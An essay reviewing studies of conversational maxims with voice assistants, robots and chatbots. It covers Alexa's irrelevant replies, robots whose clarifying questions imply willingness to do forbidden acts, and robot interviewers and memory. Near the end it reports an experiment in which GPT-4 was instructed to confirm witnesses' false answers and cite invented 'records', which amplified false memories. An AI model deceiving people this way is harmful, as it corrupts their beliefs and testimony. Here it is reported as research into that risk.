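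Schwarz (2004) argues in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* that experimenters who present irrelevant information as if it were relevant make errors of judgment look more common than they are. Outside the laboratory, treating whatever a speaker mentions as relevant is mostly a good habit, because speakers usually try to be relevant. How well it serves the recruiter depends on how reliably the chatbot picks out what matters. If the puzzles were a minor detail and the file also recorded twenty years in a law firm, a reply containing only true sentences would leave her with a false belief about Hans K.

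## Reactions when a chat partner or voice assistant breaks a maxim

In *Turing Test and Conversation*, Saygın (1999) imagines a woman who asks a friend "Do you like my hair?" and gets the answer "It's short". She already knows that it's short, so the answer seems to break the maxim of quantity. As with the remark about the film credits, the apparent violation leads her to an unstated meaning, in this case probably that he doesn't like it and would rather not say so.

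Most of the evidence shows only that people get annoyed when a chatbot or voice assistant gives replies that are too short or off the point. Some researchers take these complaints as a sign that people expect machines to follow the maxims, but a user can be annoyed by a bad reply without inferring anything from it.

### Complaints about Alexa

The most detailed record of such complaints comes from Amazon's research on its voice assistant, Alexa. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) describes laboratory sessions in which 23 people from the Seattle area, all of whom already used Alexa at home, talked to it for about an hour each. A screen suggested common tasks, such as playing music, and the researchers had chosen some that were likely to go wrong. Participants phrased the requests themselves and rated Alexa's replies from 1 to 5, and a researcher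 in the room often asked them to explain a rating.

The researchers then went through all 2,279 exchanges and tagged those in which Alexa might have broken a maxim.

| Maxim | Possible violations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Relation | 471 | 2.86 |

Violations of the maxim of relation were the most common and got the lowest ratings. One participant asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo and heard about a place in Portugal with "Monte" in its name. Another asked for the name they had given their thermostat, and Alexa gave the temperature. When participants explained low ratings, they mentioned irrelevance far more often than any other fault.

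When Alexa broke the maxim of relation in this study, it usually also failed to do what the user had asked, so it is unclear from the low ratings which of the two bothered people. They could have disliked these replies without thinking of Alexa as a conversational partner, just as someone who presses the button for tea on a vending machine would be annoyed to get soup.

Some participants also complained when Alexa told them too little. One asked about different kinds of bananas and heard "Some examples of bananas are red bananas". The participant gave this answer a 2 and wanted three or four kinds, "like ... yellow and plantains or whatever". This participant could already name other kinds and thought the list was too short. A listener who knew nothing about bananas might instead have inferred that only one kind was worth mentioning.

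Replies that were too long drew no such complaints. Alexa read the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on astronomy and got a 5. It also told someone in Seattle that a restaurant in Paris was 4,997.6 miles away, and the participant gave the reply a 4 without mentioning the decimal. Panfili and colleagues suggest that people see Alexa as a way to access the internet and expect more detail from it than from a person. Most complaints about manner were that Alexa spoke too fast, but one participant also marked down replies that sounded "mechanical or rote".

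The researchers also found that participants had no trouble talking over Alexa but disliked it when Alexa cut in. One participant had only said "set a timer for" when Alexa asked "Timer for how long?", and called this "so annoying". Another didn't love the extra tips Alexa added to a weather report. Panfili and colleagues therefore hypothesize a further maxim, "Priority", under which humans take precedence over the machine in conversation. People also dislike being cut off by other people, so how freely participants interrupted Alexa is better evidence for the maxim.

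No participant in the study heard the same replies from a person. Panfili and colleagues' claim that people tolerate more detail from Alexa than from a human therefore rests on comparing participants' reactions with the researchers' own sense of how human conversation works. The ratings are also only a rough measure of annoyance. The interrupted participant still gave Alexa a 4, the one who disliked the tips gave it a 5, and another refused to rate anything below 3.

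### Two false conclusions

One task suggested to participants was to ask Alexa for the weather in Mordor, a fictional place in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alexa misheard the name and gave the weather for Vidor, Texas. One participant, who didn't know that Mordor was fictional, asked "Is that in Texas?" and decided that Alexa was right.

Panfili and colleagues list this under quality, as a sign of how far people trust Alexa's information, but it fits the maxim of relation at least as well. Nothing in the reply placed Mordor in Texas, so the participant could conclude that it was there only by assuming that a forecast for somewhere in Texas answered the question about Mordor. However, the participant may have misheard "Vidor" as "Mordor", in which case they didn't need that assumption.

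The other participant asked three times who had hit the most home runs for the Seattle Mariners. Alexa first told her about an upcoming game, then said it wasn't sure, and finally gave her the team's total for the season and asked "Did that answer your question?" She said this last question made her think that "maybe that stat's not out there in the universe", although the statistic does exist.

Panfili and colleagues think one participant trusted Alexa's searches so much that she took repeated failure to mean there was nothing to find. People draw the same conclusion from an empty page of search results, without supposing the page is cooperating with them. But she attributed her conclusion to Alexa's closing question, which she seems to have taken as an admission that no better answer was available. Alexa asked the same question after telling another participant that nobody can count a giraffe's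 spots, so it was probably a stock phrase.

Both participants ended up with a false belief, and the second explained how she had reached it. A user can therefore draw a false conclusion from an irrelevant reply, but we can't tell from two cases how often this happens. The researchers tagged 471 possible violations of relation and asked participants about their ratings, but didn't ask what they now believed.

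### What readers conclude about the speaker

Saygın studied reactions to broken maxims using transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The transcripts came from the Loebner contest, an annual competition for programs that attempt the test. Saygın gave them to 87 adults with two questionnaires. On one, participants marked which maxims they thought the speakers had broken. On the other, they were told that one speaker in each conversation was a computer and judged how human it seemed. Some completed the maxim questionnaire first, before they knew that computers were involved, and the rest completed it second.

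Saygın and her supervisor, Ilyas Çiçekli, published the study as an article in 2002. They found that the effect of a violation depended on the maxim, as Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet explain in *Cooperation in Online Conversations* (2019). Irrelevant replies made a speaker seem very much like a machine, and too much information seemed somewhat mechanical. Too little information seemed human, because readers took it as a sign of boredom or rudeness. Violations of manner, which for Saygın included impoliteness, could also make a program seem more human. Violations of quality had no clear effect.

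Readers who didn't know a computer was involved tended to find the replies odd but still human. One asked, "Are some of these people mentally ill?" Once readers know about the computer, they can explain an irrelevant reply more simply by assuming the program didn't understand.

These readers inferred something about the speaker rather than what the speaker meant. Someone who yawns during a story reveals that he is bored, but he doesn't implicate it, because he didn't yawn in order to tell anyone. *The social cost of maxims violation* (2021) makes a similar distinction for human speakers. Listeners form impressions of people who break the maxims of relation and quantity, but these impressions usually don't depend on what the speaker meant to convey.

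A reader who decides that an irrelevant reply came from a machine may have stopped looking for an implicature. If she concludes that the program lost track of the conversation, she no longer needs to assume that the reply was relevant. Saygın notes that people can sometimes still work out an implicature, but that they disagree about whether such a reply is meaningful or nonsense.

### A student playing a chatbot

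The Loebner transcripts recorded other people's conversations with programs whose faults the researchers could not control. To place particular violations in live conversations, Jacquet and colleagues used a human actor instead of a program. They told 86 native English speakers that they would chat online with a person and an artificial intelligence (AI), both called Andrew, and have to guess which was which. A male psychology student played both parts. He replied normally as the human and broke one maxim as often as he could as the AI.

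For about a third of the participants, the AI, Andrew, gave too little information. When asked whether he had pets, Andrew might reply "Maybe. Do you?" For another third, Andrew ignored everything said earlier. He asked one participant about children, and when the participant said he had three, Andrew replied "Cool" and asked what he liked to do in general. For the rest, Andrew swapped the order of his clauses, which breaks the maxim of manner.

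The researchers timed how long participants took to reply, expecting longer delays when it was harder to work out what Andrew meant. Long messages also take longer to read and write, so they used the conversations with the "human" to predict a normal delay in seconds:

$$D = 0.15\,C_e + 0.36\,C_p - 0.0004\,C_e C_p + 9.2$$

$C_e$ is the number of characters in Andrew's message and $C_p$ is the number in the participant's reply. For a 40-character message and a 50-character reply, the formula gives a predicted delay of about 32 seconds. They subtracted the predicted delay from the actual delay and examined the difference.

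| Andrew's preceding message as the AI | Delay beyond prediction | Participants who identified the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | −1.2 s | |
| Too little information | 0.9 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Ignored the context | 7.6 s | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Clauses in the wrong order | 2.7 s | 18 of 29 (62%) |

Only the messages that ignored the context produced a reliable delay across all participants, and people identified the AI more often than chance only in that condition. This matches Saygın and Çiçekli's finding that irrelevant replies seem mechanical. However, each condition had only about 30 people, so the difference between 74% and 57% could easily be due to chance. The analysis of delays also treated every reply as a separate observation, although each participant wrote about a dozen, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

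Jacquet and colleagues attribute the delay to the effort of working out a relevant meaning, but they also mention the effort of changing topic. A father who has just said he has three children can give their names at once, but he would need time to think about what he likes to do in general, even if he never wondered why Andrew had asked. The formula corrects for the length of his answer but not for how hard it is to think of.

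The short delay after uninformative replies is just as ambiguous, because a participant who reads "Maybe" may either quickly infer that Andrew doesn't want to talk about his pets or infer nothing and answer the question that follows.

In one conversation, a participant apparently inferred something from the order of Andrew's sentences. The participant had asked if there was something Andrew would like to talk about. Andrew meant to say that he wasn't really sure and then ask what the participant was up to, but with the clauses swapped, his message was "What are you up to? I'm not really sure actually." The participant answered, "It's a bit of the same thing here". Jacquet and colleagues think the participant most likely took Andrew to be unsure about his own plans, which he had never mentioned. They also offer other readings, and they can't ask the participant which is right.

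Participants didn't know which Andrew was the AI, so they may have interpreted this message as a person's. Because the "human" Andrew never broke a maxim on purpose, the experiment can't show whether people react differently to the same violation from a machine. Showing participants the same messages, labeled as either a person's or an AI's, could have tested this.

### Ordering water from a literal robot

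*Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would make indirect requests to a robot, and whether they would stop if it didn't understand. "Could you bring me a salad?" is literally a question about ability, but speakers normally use it as a request. In this experiment the robot had to infer what people meant, rather than the other way round, and for half of the participants it didn't.

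In one experiment, 49 participants each gave a small wheeled robot three orders. Some played customers in a restaurant with a robot waiter, and others told the robot which towers of cans to knock down. An operator in another room controlled the robot. It carried out indirect requests for half the participants and took them literally for the others. When it took requests literally, it answered "Could you...?" with "Yes, I am able to do that. Please tell me your order," and responded to "I'd like..." by thanking the participant for an interesting fact.

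Indirect requests made up 52% of what participants said to get the tasks done. The average share was about 75% in the restaurant task but only 16% in the can-knocking task. One customer of the literal robot made about ten indirect requests for a glass of water before trying "My order is water", which worked. The customer then used "My order is two cakes" to ask for cake.

At one point in the dialogue, the customer may have inferred that the robot would bring water. The customer asked "Um, can I have one water?" and the robot replied "Yes, that is permissible." From a waiter, a "yes" to that question would mean that the water was coming, and the customer said "Great." But the robot then asked for the order again, so any such inference lasted only a few seconds.

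Persisting with indirect requests doesn't necessarily show that people expected the robot to reason about their intentions. Williams and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer indirect requests even to a robot that couldn't understand them, but they don't think their results support this. They suspect that participants might have used direct orders if they had known from the start that only those worked. The large gap between the restaurant and can tasks also suggests that people were following the customs of ordering food, perhaps out of habit. All seven participants who said they would be more direct next time had dealt with the literal robot, including one who planned to "speak to the robot very literally, not like a human".

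This willingness to adapt also appeared with Alexa, where one participant blamed himself for a poor answer, saying he "should've been more specific". In *Common ground, cooperation, and recipient design in human-computer interactions*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2022) similarly found that users approached a machine as if it were human and also cooperated with it to build common ground. People can make this effort whether or not they think the machine will do the same for them.

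The literal robot irritated people slightly more. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median rating for annoyance rose from 1 to 2, and the median for ease of interaction fell from 10 to 8. But participants also typically needed six utterances instead of four to complete the three orders, so they may have minded the extra work more than the breach of conversational custom.

### Preferring a reply that takes the hint

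Chatbots can now respond to many indirect requests, and people seem to like it when they do. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that hinted at what the user wanted. Some hinted at a question, some at a need for guidance ("I don't know how to start this assignment"), and some mainly expressed a feeling. Five language models replied to each message, both with and without a brief description in their instructions of the kind of intention behind it.

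In the main comparison, 84 people rated individual replies for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies written with the extra instructions scored higher on both, by an average of at most 0.4 points for any of the three kinds of message. Another 29 people then compared ten pairs of replies side by side and chose the one written with the extra instructions in 196 of 290 cases (67.6%).

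That percentage probably overstates the general preference, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where ratings in the earlier experiment differed by more than two points. They say the figure is not an estimate for the whole set of messages. The instructions also told the models what kind of intention to respond to, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have worked out the intention on their own.

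The choices measure which reply people preferred, and the implicatures were in the users' messages, not in the replies. A student who writes that she doesn't know how to start an assignment may well prefer a list of steps to a general remark about procrastination. Her choice doesn't show whether she would infer that she could safely skip anything not on the list.

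## Robots whose clarifying questions imply willingness

A robot's clarifying question can imply a willingness to act that its designers never intended. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a person who orders a robot to punch "the student" when that could mean Alice or Bob. The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", which suggests that it is willing to punch the one the person names. When the person names Alice, the robot replies that it can't punch her because that is forbidden. It would have refused to punch Bob too.

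Jackson and Williams explain this with two of Grice's maxims. A cooperative speaker asks only for information relevant to the next step (relation), and for no more than that step requires (quantity). If the robot were going to refuse anyway, the student's name would make no difference, and asking for it would break both maxims. To keep assuming that the robot is cooperating, the person has to suppose that the name matters, which suggests that the robot would punch at least one of the two students.

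The later refusal doesn't fully correct this impression. A robot that won't punch Alice might still punch Bob, and "because it is forbidden" doesn't make clear whether the rule protects everyone or only Alice.

People can ask such a question for reasons other than willingness to help. For example, someone who overhears a threat against "the student" may ask which student is meant in order to warn her. But the robot asks the person who gave the order, as if it needed only that detail before carrying it out.

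### Why the robot asks before it checks

Jackson and Williams worked with DIARC, a control system for robots. As far as they knew, it was the only one that could both ask for clarification and reason about whether an action was morally permissible. DIARC turns a spoken order into text and the text into a logical formula. It then works out whether a question such as "Can you get the ball?" is really a request, and searches for the objects that the words refer to. If it finds a single match for each phrase, another component checks whether the action is forbidden. In the original design, if two objects matched a phrase equally well, the robot asked for clarification before making that check.

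The check applies to particular actions, such as destroying the computer on the left, so the robot can't run it until it knows which computer the person means. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin write in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018) that the real aim of the question is to find out what the words refer to so that the system can continue processing the sentence.

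Asking a clarifying question before checking the rules does no harm with most orders, because a robot that asks "the red mug or the blue mug?" will normally fetch whichever one the person picks. But when the action is forbidden, the person is likely to conclude wrongly that the robot is willing to do it. Joshi's rule would require the robot to prevent that false conclusion, but the program has not yet consulted its rules when it asks the question.

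### Beliefs before and after the question

Williams and colleagues tested the effect on 47 Americans in an online experiment. Participants imagined a robot with "some rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask, "Do you mean the one on the left or the one on the right?" They then answered the same questions again.

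| Belief | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| The robot would obey an order to destroy a computer | 4.15 | 5.17 |
| The robot would believe that destroying one is permissible | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Destroying one would be permissible | 2.38 | 3.83 |

The first belief, that the robot would obey, is the closest to the implicature. Participants already leaned slightly towards it, and their rating rose by about one point. The rating for whether the act would be permissible rose more but ended just below the middle of the scale, so participants were on average unsure about it.

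Everyone in this experiment read the same exchange. Jackson and Williams (2018) point out in *Robot* that answering the same questions twice may have led participants to think that what they read in between should change their answers. Schwarz's students seem to have made a similar inference when the experimenter varied the sketch or the base rate.

A second written experiment, with 60 people, therefore added a comparison group, in which 29 people imagined telling the robot to inspect the computer and hearing it ask which one to inspect. The other 31 imagined telling it to destroy the computer and hearing it ask, "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" Before and after the exchange, both groups rated how permissible it would be to destroy a computer.

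The ratings rose more among those who read about destruction. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for this difference, not its size. For the robot's supposed view, the data were about 9,400 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not. For participants' own view, the data were 107 times more likely.

The third experiment, from 2019, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams replaced the written dialogue with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. The 58 viewers first saw a person ask Pepper whether a colleague's experiment was still running. Pepper replied that it had been running all night and pointed to one of two computers. After giving their first ratings, half the viewers saw the person say "Please knock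 over the computer", and the other half saw the person say "Please inspect the computer". In both videos, Pepper asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right.

Both permissibility ratings rose more in the group that heard "knock over", by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much the changes varied between people). If the changes followed a bell curve, the average viewer in this group had a larger increase than about 85% of the comparison group. The estimates are imprecise because each group had only 29 people, and each effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

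Neither of these later experiments measured whether participants thought the robot would obey. A robot could regard an act as forbidden and still do it when ordered, so the most direct evidence of implied willingness comes from the experiment without a comparison group.

### The robot's question or the person's order

The comparison groups heard the robot ask a different question, but they also heard a different order. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order alone, or repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer, could have raised the ratings.

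In the video, the order comes from a polite person who seems to work in the laboratory. Viewers may have assumed that this person had a good reason, perhaps that the computer was broken, and found the act more acceptable whatever Pepper said next. Participants in the written experiments may have been even more likely to assume a good reason, because they imagined giving the order themselves, and people don't usually imagine themselves wrecking important equipment for no reason.

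In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) raises the concern about the polite person but doubts that it affected the results, because viewers had clearly rated the act as impermissible at the start. However, they gave those ratings before hearing the order, so the order could still have changed their minds. Jackson suggests that future experiments collect the first ratings after the order and before the robot's question. Hearing the order for the first time could then not explain any later change.

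The wording of the robot's question also matters. "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" presupposes that the robot should destroy one of them. Participants could have picked up that presupposition without considering why the robot needed to know. The first experiment's question, "Do you mean the one on the left or the one on the right?", was a better test of the implicature because it presupposes only that the person meant one of them.

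### A robot that checks each reading first

Jackson and Williams changed DIARC so that the moral check comes before a clarifying question. When a phrase fits several objects, the program considers a separate reading of the order for each one. It simulates each reading in a copy of the robot's model of the world. A reading passes if the robot could carry it out without doing anything forbidden or bringing about a forbidden state. The number of readings that pass determines what the robot says next.

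They demonstrated this with a simulated robot that was forbidden to destroy anything or to fetch a certain fragile vase. The scene also contained a plastic vase and two notebooks, one red and one green.

| Order | Readings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Both notebooks | Asks which one the person wants |
| "Get the vase" | The plastic vase | States that it assumes the person wants the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts the job |
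| "Destroy the notebook" | Neither notebook | Explains why it can't destroy either |

The robot can still get an order wrong. If the person wanted a third vase that the robot hadn't seen, it would fetch the plastic one. A vague order such as "Take the thing to the place" might have hundreds of interpretations, too many to simulate or list.

The new questions could create a different false implicature. When several readings pass, the robot asks about those without mentioning the ones it has ruled out. If the scene had two plastic vases as well as the fragile one, it would ask which plastic vase the person wanted. Someone who meant the fragile vase might conclude that the robot hadn't noticed it.

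To evaluate the new design, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a person learns from Pepper that nobody else is in the office, jokes about deserving a bonus and asks Pepper to "go steal the cash box". In one video, Pepper gives the old system's reply and asks whether the person wants it to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, Pepper gives the new system's reply and says it can't steal either box because stealing is a forbidden action.

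Viewers who heard the question were more likely to think Pepper would consider the theft permissible (Bayes factor of about 12,900). They also rated the theft as more permissible themselves, though the evidence for this was much weaker (Bayes factor of 19). Viewers thought the robot that refused was more intelligent and its reply more appropriate.

Both groups heard the same order, so it can't explain these differences. But the refusal stated the robot's rule outright, which gave viewers who heard it good reason to think Pepper considered theft wrong. The two groups would therefore have differed even if the question had implied nothing. Jackson and Williams allow for this when they conclude that the new reply either reinforced the norm against stealing or avoided weakening it.

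A third reply that revealed nothing about the robot's attitude, such as "Sorry, I didn't hear that", could separate these explanations. If viewers rated the theft as more permissible after the question than after this neutral reply, the question itself must have had an effect.

The video with the question also ends before the person can choose a box. In practice, the old system would have refused once the person chose. Jackson and Williams expect that showing this refusal would reduce the difference between the groups but not eliminate it, because refusing to steal one box doesn't rule out stealing the other. If the robot explained that stealing is forbidden, though, the rule would cover both boxes.

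### Willingness and permission

People could also infer willingness without assuming that the robot meant to convey it, since a program that offers a choice usually carries out whichever option the user picks. Participants in the written experiments also knew that the robot's ethical training was rudimentary, so they could take the question as a sign that the training hadn't worked and that the robot would obey.

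None of the four experiments included a person who received the order and asked the same question, so it is unclear whether people infer willingness more readily from a robot than from a person. They might do so because they expect robots to obey, whereas a human assistant who calmly asked which computer to knock over might seem to be joking. But they might infer it less readily from a robot if they know that its questions can be automatic. Researchers could test this with a source-label design, attributing the question to either a robot or a new laboratory assistant.

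A robot's willingness to destroy a computer doesn't make it right, so willingness alone doesn't explain why participants would think it permissible. Jackson and Williams suggest that people see robots as social and moral agents, whose apparent willingness to break a norm can weaken it for others. They also suggest that participants may have thought the robot knew the computers weren't really important, or that its creator had a good reason for making it able to destroy them. In either of these cases, participants could have changed their minds about the situation while still believing that it is wrong to damage important equipment. Asking them whether the computers were still in use would help distinguish these explanations.

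All four experiments came from one laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines and had participants read or watch scripted exchanges. Jackson and Williams leave open whether the effect would occur with a voice assistant that has no body, such as Siri. A chatbot built on a language model could create a similar false implicature without DIARC's sequence of stages. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and the chatbot asks whether it is for work or school. The user would probably expect to get the note after answering, but the chatbot might still refuse to write it.

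## Leading questions and test questions asked by robots

A question reveals something about what the questioner knows and wants. A traveller who asks when the last train leaves presumably doesn't know and wants to find out. When a driving examiner asks what a road sign means, the learner assumes that the examiner knows the answer and is testing her. A detective who asks a witness which way the van turned seems to know that there was a van.

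People who heard a robot ask a clarifying question drew conclusions about what the robot was willing to do. In other studies, robots asked eyewitnesses leading questions or asked young children questions that tested their understanding of other people's beliefs. The effect of these questions may depend on what people think the questioner knows.

### A lawyer asks about the bushes

Loftus (1975) argued that questions asked shortly after an event can distort a witness's memory of it. In one of her experiments, people watched a short film taken from a moving car, and some then had to answer "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The film showed no school bus, but a week later these people were more likely than the others to remember one. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

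Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, doubted that the wording alone caused the effect. In the laboratory, the question came from nobody in particular, so participants had no reason to distrust its presupposition. Outside the laboratory, a listener may think that the speaker doesn't know the facts or wants to mislead her.

In the experiment, 106 students saw six slides of a staged collision between two cars and then answered 13 questions. For one group, four of the questions presupposed things that were not in the slides. One of these asked whether "the bushes" on a corner could have blocked a driver's view. Another group got the same questions under a note saying that the lawyer for the driver who hit the other car had prepared them. A control group read neutral versions, such as whether "anything" on the corner could have blocked the view.

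Two days later, the students said whether they had seen the four missing things. The control group reported seeing 0.43 of them on average. The average was 0.94 among students whose leading questions had no stated source, but only 0.54 among those who thought the questions came from the lawyer.

A lawyer wasn't at the scene and has a client to protect, so a witness has two reasons to doubt the lawyer's presuppositions. In another experiment, 111 high-school students read an account of the accident from someone who had been there. When a bystander's account contained three false details, students later reported seeing 1.11 of them on average. When the driver who caused the accident gave the same details, they reported 0.78. When the account contained no false details, they reported 0.58. The driver was in a position to know what was there, so the students probably discounted his account because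 he had a motive to invent details.

Over a third of the effect remained when the driver was the source, though people who read his words did not reliably differ from the control group. The results may also reflect caution rather than memory, since the lawyer's note told students to consider the source of the questions. Dodd and Bradshaw reply that the lawyer's group said "yes" about as often as the others to things that really were in the slides. But some of those things, such as the dents in the car, were hard to forget, and a student who had become cautious only about vague memories would have answered the same way.

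This argument gives no clear prediction for robots. A robot has no client, so people have less reason to suspect it of deceit, but they may also doubt that it knows anything about the accident.

### A robot asks about a theft

Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*. The 101 participants all watched a slideshow of a crime, then played a trivia game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Either a person or NAO then interviewed them, and the interview contained either misleading or control information about the slides. After more trivia with the robot, they took a memory test on paper.

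The misleading information impaired people's memory by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from a human interviewer, but had no reliable effect when it came from the robot. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013), the slides showed a man stealing money and a calculator from a drawer while pretending to fix a chair, and the misleading questions mentioned objects that weren't there. A hidden person controlled the robot. Both kinds of interviewer used the same script, and Bethel said her team had even told the human interviewers "to be as robotic as possible".

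This is close to a source-label design, except that participants met the interviewer instead of reading about it. The two interviewers therefore differed in voice, face and movement, as well as in what participants believed about them.

The contrast is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The abstract reports separate tests for the human and robot interviewers, each with about 48 people. A rough calculation from those figures puts the robot's effect at 0.1 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.65. If the robot's small effect was in the same direction as the human's, the difference between them is just short of statistical significance (p of about 0.08).

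### Why a robot might mislead people less

Participants may have assumed that the human interviewer had seen the slideshow but the robot had not. They would then have had good reason to accept "the wrench" from a person but not from NAO. If so, they were judging what the source knew, much as Dodd and Bradshaw's students judged what the driver wanted. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that the robot had a record of the slides and others that the human interviewer had never seen them.

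Social pressure is another possible explanation. People may go along with a person's false suggestion because contradicting someone is awkward, and later remember the suggestion as fact. Bethel's participants took the memory test on paper, so they were no longer answering the interviewer when they made their mistakes. Social pressure would have had to affect their memory earlier, for example by making them picture the missing object during the interview.

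Research with children is more directly relevant to pressure. Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, examined interviews from a study in which misleading information impaired children's memory when it came from a human but not when it came from a robot. Although the interviewers were supposed to follow a protocol designed to get accurate testimony from children, the humans asked more questions, gave more affirmation and encouraged the children more with gestures and expressions than the robot interviewers did. The humans also talked more while getting to know the children, though not later in the interview.

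Buchanan concludes that the robot put less social pressure on the children because it was less able to chat and respond. That is plausible, but it means the robot and the human interviewer gave the children different interviews. A person who followed the robot's script exactly might also have misled them less than the human interviewer did.

The human interviewers also broke the protocol by mentioning things they already knew about the event. This could have misled children even if the interviewers didn't pressure them. An interviewer who correctly mentions a detail of the event shows that she knows what happened, which makes her next presupposition more believable.

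Okanda, Kanda and colleagues (2013), in *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, at least partly separated the effect of a robot interviewer from the effect of being questioned in person. They asked 115 Japanese children yes-or-no questions about objects such as an apple and a coffee filter. Half the correct answers were "yes". An unfamiliar woman asked the questions in person, or a woman or a robot asked them on video.

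Four-year-olds said "yes" too often only when the woman questioned them in person. When asked about unfamiliar objects on video, they leaned towards "no" whether a woman or a robot was asking. An experimenter sat beside the children during the videos, so an adult's presence alone did not make them favour "yes". Three-year-olds leaned towards "yes" in nearly every condition, which Okanda and colleagues attribute to impulsive answering.

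For the older children, replacing a live adult with a video seems to have mattered more than replacing a woman with a robot. But no child met the robot in person, so the experiment didn't test whether a live robot would have made them agree too. Children could also have said "yes" to a question about a coffee filter without forming a false memory.

The roboticist Bilge Mutlu offered an explanation in the article on Mississippi State University's website. He said people have good mental models of humans but not of robots, so they may not pick up a robot's behavioural cues. Participants had already played a game with NAO, but one game is unlikely to have made its behaviour familiar.

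A robot's novelty might also distract people. Someone watching its arms may miss the word that introduces a false detail, and so not remember that detail later. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, Wood et al. (2013) had children talk about a recent school event with either an adult or a child-sized robot called KASPAR. The children behaved very similarly with both, but they looked at the two interviewers differently, and the interviews differed in length.

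An unusual interviewer could even help attentive people resist misinformation. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) explain in *The history of an idea* that witnesses often accept misinformation because they lose track of whether a detail came from the event or from something they heard later. A detail spoken by a small robot may be easier to trace to its source. Researchers could ask participants which objects the interviewer had mentioned, to distinguish those who had kept the sources apart from those who had missed the false detail. People who had missed the detail would not recall it, while those who had kept the sources apart would remember the robot saying it.

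The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* concludes that people believe what robots tell them even when they dislike or distrust the robots. In its two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and read a misleading witness statement supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between, and its appearance did not affect how much people were misled. But the experiments had no human author for comparison, so they don't show whether robots mislead people less than humans do. The witness statement also asserted the misleading detail directly, whereas a leading question takes it for granted.

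### A chatbot that confirms wrong answers

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report a finding that seems to contradict Bethel's result, which might suggest that witnesses would be safe with a chatbot. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50.

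One group took the memory test without an interview. Another filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The other two groups answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. With one of these groups, the chatbot moved on to the next question after each answer, while with the other it used the language model GPT-4 to comment on the answer.

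The memory test asked about the five false details, and people took it again a week later.

| Interview | False memories (out of 5) | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that gave feedback | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The chatbot that gave feedback produced reliably more false memories than the form or the scripted chatbot. On average, its users accepted 36.4% of the five false details. Chan and colleagues sometimes incorrectly describe this figure as the share of users who were misled.

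The chatbot did much more than ask leading questions, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm answers that matched either the truth or the false detail. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers had left the car, the chatbot replied that this was correct, repeated the detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. When another participant doubted that one of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

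These replies contained outright falsehoods, so people could be misled without drawing any implicature. The mention of records also gave people a reason to trust the chatbot over their own memory. Repetition may have contributed too. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which misinformation had a stronger effect when people encountered it three times instead of once.

The scripted chatbot is the better comparison with Bethel's robot, because it asked leading questions without commenting on the answers. People who answered its questions had more than twice as many false memories as those who had no interview. Some of that difference may come from the interview itself, because the control group, unlike Dodd and Bradshaw's, didn't answer neutral questions. But the number of false memories did not differ reliably between the scripted chatbot and the online form, so the experiment provides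 no evidence that people discounted leading questions because an AI asked them.

That seems to conflict with Bethel's finding, but people may have assumed that a "police chatbot" had access to the case file and that a robot from a trivia game knew nothing about the theft. The chatbot also asked its questions in text, without a voice or a moving body to distract people. Familiarity doesn't explain the conflict. False memories were more common among people with less experience of chatbots, but also among people with more experience of AI technology in general. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a novel machine protects witnesses.

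None of the four groups had a human interviewer. Loftus and colleagues write that the chatbots produced more false memories than a "more conventional" method of interviewing, but that method was the online form. A police officer who confirmed wrong answers and cited records might have caused at least as many false memories. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback increased false memories in witness interviews. They also cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people false information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as a human did.

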